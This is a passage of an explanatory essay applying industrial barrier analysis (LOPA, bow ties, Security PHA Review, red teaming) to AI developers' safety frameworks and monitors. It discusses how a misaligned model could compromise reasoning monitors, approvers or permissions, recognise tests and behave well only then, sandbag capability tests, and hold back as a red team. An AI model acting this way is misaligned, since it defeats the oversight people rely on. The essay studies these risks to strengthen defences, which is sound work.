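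Some tests may never have measured the danger well. For misalignment, xAI's August 2025 framework accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even if MASK were relevant, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

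Training can make tests less informative too. If developers train a model until it passes their tests for deception, it may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways that the tests miss. The former risk assessor at ExxonMobil describes this as turning evident failures into hidden ones. This can happen without the developers intending it, and even if the model doesn't recognise when it is being tested.

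### Promises that lose their force

A developer's promise to pause or add safeguards is a barrier with the usual three parts (detect, decide and act), and revising the framework can weaken each one. SaferAI's researchers recorded changes at the two companies that updated their frameworks during the study.

| Part of the promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Google DeepMind's monitoring draws on misuse incidents, continued testing and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring" |
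| Decide | Google DeepMind names three councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Act | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |

Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one and removed their numerical benchmarks. An earlier version of the framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. The later version refers only to "historical rates", so an auditor has no number to check.

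xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. The February 2025 version was a draft, which makes the change somewhat less serious than withdrawing a policy already in force. In the August version, xAI (2025) still listed numerical thresholds, but as ones it "may utilize", and xAI kept that phrase in December.

OpenAI removed safety drills from its framework in 2025. Drills test staff in the way that proof tests check equipment. If nobody has practised shutting down a model, the company does not know whether its staff can do it in time. NVIDIA, by contrast, promises regular drills in its framework.

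The same revision changed OpenAI's limit on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. Some of the difference comes from new definitions, since the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards and the new levels describe a model's abilities before safeguards are applied. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which is harder to explain by the new definitions.

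By July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts".

Developers reply that they revise their frameworks as they learn. In its June framework, xAI (2026) says that its approach may change as it gains experience. Anthropic had good reasons to drop test requirements that it could not meaningfully meet. Revisions can also tighten a framework. The version of Google DeepMind's framework with the vaguer wording also extended safety reviews to some internal deployments. Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company publishes and not what it does, but they point out that outsiders cannot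 easily tell without an explanation.

An auditor could look for three signs that a revision reflects learning: evidence that the old promise was a poor one, a new safeguard on the same threat pathway, and no release right afterward that the old version would have blocked. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. That is better than a silent change, but a good reason for removing a barrier does not replace it, so the auditor still has to check which safeguards remain on every pathway that relied on the pause.

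### Testing after each change

The proof-test formula measures the interval between tests in years because valves wear out with time. For an AI monitor, the number of new models since the last test may matter more than the number of years.

Suppose a company replaces its internal model every three months, and each new model has a 5% chance of defeating the monitor without anyone noticing. If the company tests the monitor once a year, right after one of the upgrades, the monitor will on average be useless about 7% of the time. If it tests the monitor on every new model before putting the model to work, a good test would remove that source of failure. Chemical plants have a similar practice called *management of change*, which requires a safety review before anyone alters the equipment or the process.

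Safeguards can weaken over time even if the model stays the same, because attackers find new techniques and better tools. Developers therefore need to test safeguards after every significant change and at fixed intervals. Naver, a South Korean company, already promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Developers could apply the same rule to safeguards.

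Stelling and colleagues found that companies were worse at checking whether safeguards remain effective than at tracking what models can do. The highest score for checking safeguards was 43%. Research has a similar gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers every stage from planning to mitigation but leaves monitoring and review for possible later editions.

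A useful test would include the whole barrier. Testers would give the new model harmless tasks that resemble sabotage, leave the normal monitors running, and see whether somebody stops the model in time. They would not warn the staff on duty. If the barrier fails, the company would need a substitute until it is repaired, as in Norway. The substitute could be, for example, human approval for risky actions or a delay in using the model.

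### What an auditor would need to see

The measures of drift that Carlucci and colleagues propose, such as the time from an alert to a response, would cover part of this. An auditor would also need indicators for the model, the tests and the promises.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Model version in the last test of each barrier | The company now runs a newer model |
| Share of planted harmful actions that the whole barrier stops | The share falls after an upgrade |
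| Hardest tasks the model can do without written reasoning | They now include steps on a threat pathway |
| Model's control over its reasoning text | It can leave out what a monitor looks for |
| Barriers switched off, impaired or overdue for a test | The list grows, or nobody has arranged a substitute |
| Scores on capability and safeguard tests | Nearly every model or filter gets top marks |
| Changes to commitments on each pathway | A promise disappears with no reason or replacement |

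The second row comes closest to measuring a PFD. With 200 planted actions, a barrier with a PFD of 0.01 should miss about two, and one with a PFD of 0.05 about ten. That difference is usually large enough to notice a fivefold increase in PFD, but detecting much smaller changes would require many more planted actions.

These indicators are adequate only if they give warning before a barrier fails. Companies could check this by setting warning levels in advance and recording the indicators for a year or two. During that time, independent testers would plant new kinds of harmful action without telling the company when. If the barriers stop fewer of these actions while every other indicator stays within its warning level, the list of indicators is missing something important. If the other indicators worsen first, auditors have reason to trust them.

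A single company would probably release too few models in that time to settle the matter, so developers would have to pool their results, as offshore companies do in Norway. They would first need to agree on what counts as a test and what counts as a failure. UK AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and these definitions would be a sensible place to start.

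A quicker check is to reconstruct the indicators for the weeks before a known failure and see whether any would have raised an alarm. For example, a current list of models running without monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would have included the model that got out.

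## Does barrier analysis work against a threat that adapts?

Engineers developed barrier analysis for equipment that wears out and people who make mistakes, and sceptics doubt that it still works when the threat can study the barriers. A pipe corrodes at the same rate whether the safeguard behind it is strong or weak, but an attacker, or a capable AI model with goals of its own, may look for the weak safeguard first.

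### When the threat chooses the pathway

Suppose three pathways lead to the same disaster. The barriers on two of them each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, and the barrier on the third has a PFD of 0.3. If accidents start equally often on each pathway, the share that get through is the average:

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.11

A threat that knows which barrier is weakest will use the third pathway every time, so the share is the maximum:

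max(0.01, 0.01, 0.3) = 0.3

The developer might then improve the third barrier until its PFD is 0.001. The average falls to 0.007, but an adaptive threat switches to one of the other two pathways and gets through 1% of the time. That is still thirty times better than before, but lowering the third barrier's PFD from 0.01 to 0.001 did not help against this threat, because the other two pathways were by then easier. Strengthening one of those two first would not have helped either, because the threat would still have used the third.

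Attackers can also decide how often to try. Take a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests. If its misses are independent, someone who sends 100 different requests has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

chance of getting at least one through. If that request then works every time, the filter's PFD against this person is close to 1. A valve that sticks once by chance gives nobody a similar advantage. Limits on access therefore matter more against an attacker than against an accident. If the company closes an account after five refused requests, the chance falls to about 5%, provided the person cannot open another account.

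An attacker can affect every term in the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) formula and can also undermine its assumption that barriers fail independently. The beta-factor model describes barriers that happen to fail together, but an attacker can deliberately search for the cases in which they do.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using a formula much like the one in LOPA:

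Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Some formulas calculate risk by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that these formulas can lead people to spend money in the wrong places, partly because they leave out correlations between the terms.

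Thieves try to rob each of two hypothetical warehouses on one night in ten. The first has a guard who catches everyone but is away one night in ten. The second has a guard who is always there but misses 30% of thieves. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 robberies a night for the first and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the second, so the second looks three times as risky. But if the thieves know when the first guard is away, they will come only on those nights and always succeed. The first warehouse then has 0.1 robberies a night, more than three times as many as the second.

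The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, made a related criticism in 2008 when it reviewed a DHS assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. DHS had asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice on the way to an attack, then put the answers into an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step. The council's committee objected that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should work out what terrorists want, know and can afford, and calculate their choices from that. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS corrected it, though it was willing to keep event trees alongside other models.

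*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, describes one of those models, which has three stages. First, the defender buys defences too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack its money and technology allow. The defender then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The best set of defences is the one that leaves the least damage after the attacker has made its best choice. The committee called this approach very conservative, but thought that good managers should prepare for the worst attack.

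DHS (2008) had seen a draft and rejected much of it. It said that the experts it consulted disagreed about whether terrorists' choices could be inputs, and that intelligence analysts already allowed for terrorists' cunning when they estimated probabilities. It also thought the committee's models made terrorists too clever, because they assumed an attacker always knows which early choices will eventually do the most harm. Even the government's own models could not always predict that. A realistic model would need to know what terrorists *believe* an attack would do, which is even harder to find out than what they are doing.

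Cox and Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, continued the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They were responding to a 2010 article in which Barry Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorism and for natural disasters. Brown and Cox gave small examples in which the difference matters. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The terrorists learn the ranking, avoid the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and avoid the bottom two because they will probably fail. They choose the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

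Another example concerns past records. The defender has data on two types of attack but does not know which attackers were skilled.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| All (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the top row only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender relying on that row would strengthen its defences against type A, and if this pushed attackers towards type B, each group's success rate would nearly double. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its records of attempted misuse if it cannot tell experts from beginners.

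Attackers can also do research before they act. In a third example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can put its whole budget into one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it and cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Whole budget on B | Budget split |
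|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) A defender who assumes that the attacker knows only what the defender knows will spend everything on B. If the defender cannot tell which row is true, splitting the budget is safer, because its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called *robust optimisation*, in which the defender picks the option with the best worst case across everything the attacker might know.

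Ezell objected that analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that nobody can account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both answers are right, but a counterexample does not show that a better method exists for thousands of targets, and DHS was right that real attackers are not all-knowing.

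Much therefore depends on how well informed the threat is, and this varies a good deal among the threats AI developers face. A stranger trying to get help with a weapon may know very little about the company's filters, while an AI agent working inside the company may have read the documents that describe them.

### Safeguards that nobody can hack

Chemical companies faced a similar problem when they connected their plants to computer networks. An intruder might both cause an accident and switch off the safeguards against it. The book *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes a method for finding scenarios in which this is possible. PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the family of studies that includes HAZOP.

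The analysts start with the scenarios a HAZOP team has already written down. For each one, they ask whether a hacker could produce the cause and then defeat each safeguard. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) counts control loops, automatic safety systems and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, but not mechanical devices such as relief valves. If any safeguard is unhackable, the analysts move on to the next scenario. If the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, they look up how bad the outcome would be and set a level of computer security to match. When that level would be impractically high, they can recommend adding a safeguard that no cyberattack can affect, which removes the scenario from the calculation (ISA, 2016).

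The better-equipped petrol depot has three safeguards against an overflow: an operator with an alarm, a controller watching a screen at the pipeline company, and an automatic shut-off. A hacker might be able to defeat all three. The pathway to the river would then still have a safeguard, because the bund is just a wall. The pathway to a vapour explosion would have none, even though the LOPA estimate for an overflow was once in 10,000 years. The depot could add a valve that a float closes without any electronics.

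The analysts ask only whether an attack is possible, not how likely it is, so the result does not change when an attacker changes plans. The idea has spread beyond one book. According to ISA, the IEC 61511 standard now requires a security risk assessment of automatic safety systems, and one published procedure for this assessment has analysts look for scenarios in which the initiating event and all the control barriers can be hacked. Marszal goes further in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, saying that well-designed plants do not need cybersecurity to prevent a catastrophic release. He runs a consultancy in this field, and his claim holds only if a mechanical safeguard is available for every serious scenario.

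Other engineers have tried to keep the arithmetic. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to the formula both as a new kind of initiating event and as a new way for safeguards to fail. The paper concentrates on a plant's control system and its separate safety system. These usually have their own sensors, valves and power supplies, so their physical failures are close to independent. But a data link often connects them, and a hacker who has taken over one system may be able to use the link to reach the other.

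In the simplest case, the hacker can cross the link in only one direction. Let *a* be the probability that an attack on the control system succeeds, *s* the probability that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, and *x* the probability of getting from the control system to the safety system. The probability of losing both is then

P = a × (s + x − sx)

With a = 0.1, s = 0.01 and no link, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If there is a link and x = 0.5, it becomes

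0.1 × (0.01 + 0.5 − 0.005) = 0.05,

about fifty times as high. Making the safety system itself harder to attack would barely help, because nearly all the risk now comes through the link. This is a useful result, and it depends little on the exact inputs.

To get the formula's inputs, Tantawy and colleagues suggest mapping every route into the system and hiring testers to try them. This can show how difficult an attack is today, but the formula also requires the frequency of attempted attacks, which Brown and Cox say a defender cannot reliably estimate. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) explores a way to avoid estimating that frequency. Engineers often design a bridge to carry several times its expected load, and the extra strength is its margin. A similar margin against cyberattack would express how far an attack's difficulty exceeds the attacker's ability,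 with no need for a likelihood. According to the paper, however, nobody yet has a working measure of this margin.

Updating a bow tie continuously does not solve the problem either. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents bow ties for self-driving vehicles that recalculate the risk as conditions change, such as when rain makes emergency braking less likely to work. Over 600 simulated runs, the estimates correlated strongly with collisions. This is valuable for a changing environment, but an adaptive threat can target weak barriers, which rain does not do. The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently.

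### Which barriers are beyond a model's reach?

An AI equivalent of Security PHA Review would check whether each pathway that starts with a misaligned model has at least one barrier the model cannot compromise. Hackers cannot switch off a relief valve, and false pressure readings cannot affect it because it responds to the pressure itself. Ideally, a barrier against a model should have both properties.

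| Safeguard against a misaligned model inside the company | What it depends on | Can the model affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal to do harm | The model's training | Yes, entirely |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Text that the model writes | Partly |
| Person who approves actions | Often the model's explanation | Partly |
| Access limits that a separate system enforces | Permissions that staff control | Only if it can change the permissions or the system |
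| Computers with no outside connection | The absence of a link | Only through a person or another physical route |

The barrier in the last row is the most like a relief valve, but it is also the most restrictive. A coding agent needs access to a company's code to work on it. For much useful work, the best available barrier is therefore a set of narrow permissions that someone other than the model must control. Anthropic similarly recommends compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review to prevent "excessive sabotage opportunities".

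The table would need regular revision. For example, a model may have no way to alter a permission system until an engineer asks it to maintain the software that runs the system. The bow tie diagram stays the same when this happens, and the engineer may only be trying to save time. An auditor should treat such access as a degradation factor and look for it in the permission records.

Systems analysis has the same problem, since FRAM leaves out adversaries, as HAZOP does. Both methods can still identify causes to put in the diagram, but someone then has to ask how an adversary who wanted the accident would use them.

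### When a model recognises the test

All these judgments need evidence, and a model that is part of the threat may influence the evidence too. If the model recognises a test, it may behave well only during the test, so good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a model would attempt sabotage at 10% of its opportunities, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. The developer would measure a rate of

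0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1%, and underestimate the frequency of the initiating event by a factor of ten. More tests of the same kind would make the wrong figure look more precise.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI can automate research, models might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be good at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect". This admission is unusually frank for a safety framework, but it appears among the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

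Collman, Rogero and Brewer think such doubts should apply to every framework. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, appeared in a series published by MIRI, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned about advanced AI, though it gives their own views, not MIRI's. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones it cannot detect. They found that most frameworks attempt the first task, but that the third is largely absent.

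Collman and colleagues draw part of their evidence from words that developers leave out. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", where they would have written that the company *assesses* the models to pose such risks. The difference matters because tests can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. The testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out, or the model may have held back. Collman and colleagues note that researchers who detected a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model tried to conceal it. Several different abilities could also each be enough for the same harm, so a developer that watches for one may miss another.

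They also argue that a small gap can matter more than its size suggests. Against an opponent that searches for weaknesses, covering 99% of possible attacks can mean "a 1% rate of successful defense". This reasoning, which also applies to the example with three pathways, is too pessimistic for a weak or badly informed attacker, who may never find the gap, but reasonable for one that can search widely and try again.

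The five frameworks they reviewed date from between December 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all revised theirs since, so some of the criticism no longer applies. Anthropic, for example, now acknowledges in its policy that it cannot guarantee safety against "continually adaptive attackers". A more lasting criticism is that no framework gave a figure for *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. In another essay in the series, the former ExxonMobil risk assessor whose work MIRI published points out that mature industries routinely give decision-makers this figure. NASA, for instance, accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission.

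Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probabilities for total risk and for the reliability of each safeguard, but Brown and Cox's work on terrorism shows that such probabilities can mislead when the threat is intelligent. Both can be right, depending on how the numbers are used. A developer's estimate of total risk shows the public how much risk the company believes it is imposing on them, and gives critics a specific figure to dispute. It does not show the company which barrier to build next, and nobody should treat it as a measurement.

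### Testing against the worst case

Barrier analysts can reasonably reply to much of this that an adaptive threat can use only the pathways it can find, with the abilities and access it has. Brown and Cox themselves favour planning for worst-case attacks "based on adversary capabilities", which they say is how the US military assesses infrastructure.

A developer could do the same by testing the whole set of barriers instead of estimating a PFD for each. It would assemble a *red team*, people or models that play the attacker, with at least the abilities and access of the real threat. The red team would choose its own pathway, and the developer would record the most successful attack the team found. In the example with three pathways, a good red team would soon focus on the third and succeed 30% of the time. That figure replaces the PFDs and does not depend on how often anyone will attack.

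How much weight to give this result depends on the threat's abilities. An attacker who picks pathways at random would succeed 11% of the time, and one who identifies the weakest pathway half the time and otherwise guesses would succeed about 20% of the time. An auditor could report the range from 11% to 30% and explain where each kind of threat falls within it. This would address DHS's objection that attackers are not all-knowing, without requiring the auditor to know exactly what they know.

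Anthropic similarly relies on models' limited ability. It writes in its policy that the first arguments about misaligned models may be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". If a model cannot carry out a complicated plan unnoticed, the company does not need to know whether it would try. But this argument will stop holding as models improve, and it depends on tests of ability, which a model might deliberately fail.

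Worst-case testing has the same weakness when a model plays the attacker. If the model holds back, the barriers will look stronger than they are. Using several models as well as human experts, and counting the most successful attack from any of them, would help. If a newer model does worse than an older one at attacking the same barriers, the developer should find out why before trusting the result. A human team is less likely to hold back, but it may miss attacks that a more capable model would try.

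In its first framework, OpenAI planned something like this for abilities. It would test versions of its models specially adapted to each dangerous task, to measure the "worst known case". Collman and colleagues object to the word "known", since a later user may find a better way to bring out an ability. Their objection applies to any red team, because its best attack is only the best one so far. The developer should therefore record how much time and access the team had, and how many new attacks it was still finding when it stopped. A two-month test is more reassuring if the team found its last successful attack on the second day than if it was still finding new ones at the end.

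Red teams are also of limited use for deciding what to build. The National Research Council noted that they reveal vulnerabilities but do not directly show how to divide money between defences. To decide that, a developer needs the full set of pathways, so it can see which pathway the threat would take after each repair.

### Empty pathways and multiplied probabilities

Finding a pathway with no barrier does not depend on any probability, and it matters more when the threat can choose its pathway. In the earlier example, nine of the ten pathways had good barriers and the tenth had none. Accidental initiating events occurred once a year in total and led to about one disaster in ten years. An attacker who made one attempt a year, always through the tenth pathway, would cause a disaster every year. Adding barriers to the other nine would not reduce that rate. A barrier with a PFD of 0.1 on the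 tenth would reduce the rate to about one disaster in ten years, until the attacker found a way to defeat it repeatedly.

The three tests for a valid barrier also still apply, with some changes. An *effective* barrier has to work against someone who knows about it. An *independent* barrier also has to be free from the threat's influence, which is what Security PHA Review checks for. An *auditable* barrier has to be one that the developer can check without relying on evidence the threat controls.

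LOPA's final multiplication cannot show that a pathway is safe from an intelligent threat. A result such as "once in 100,000 years" combines a guess about the attacker's intentions with failure rates that the attacker can change. The method still works for accidental causes on the same diagram, such as an engineer connecting a model to the wrong network. An auditor could assess the two kinds of cause separately, using frequencies for accidents and the best attack found for threats that adapt.

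A diagram can still miss a pathway that an attacker will discover. Red teams also help with this, because their successful attacks may follow routes that the analysts had not considered. The analysts should add each of these routes to the bow tie as a new pathway, even after the developer has fixed the flaw that the team used.

Publishing test results would affect the threat. In Brown and Cox's example with two plans, there is a 28% chance that neither would work. In that case, an attacker who can check both in advance will give up, while a less informed one would go ahead with one of them. Credible information about strong defences can therefore prevent some attempts. A developer might publish its results for well-protected pathways and show the rest only to its auditors. But if the set of pathways is public, the omissions would reveal which ones are less protected.
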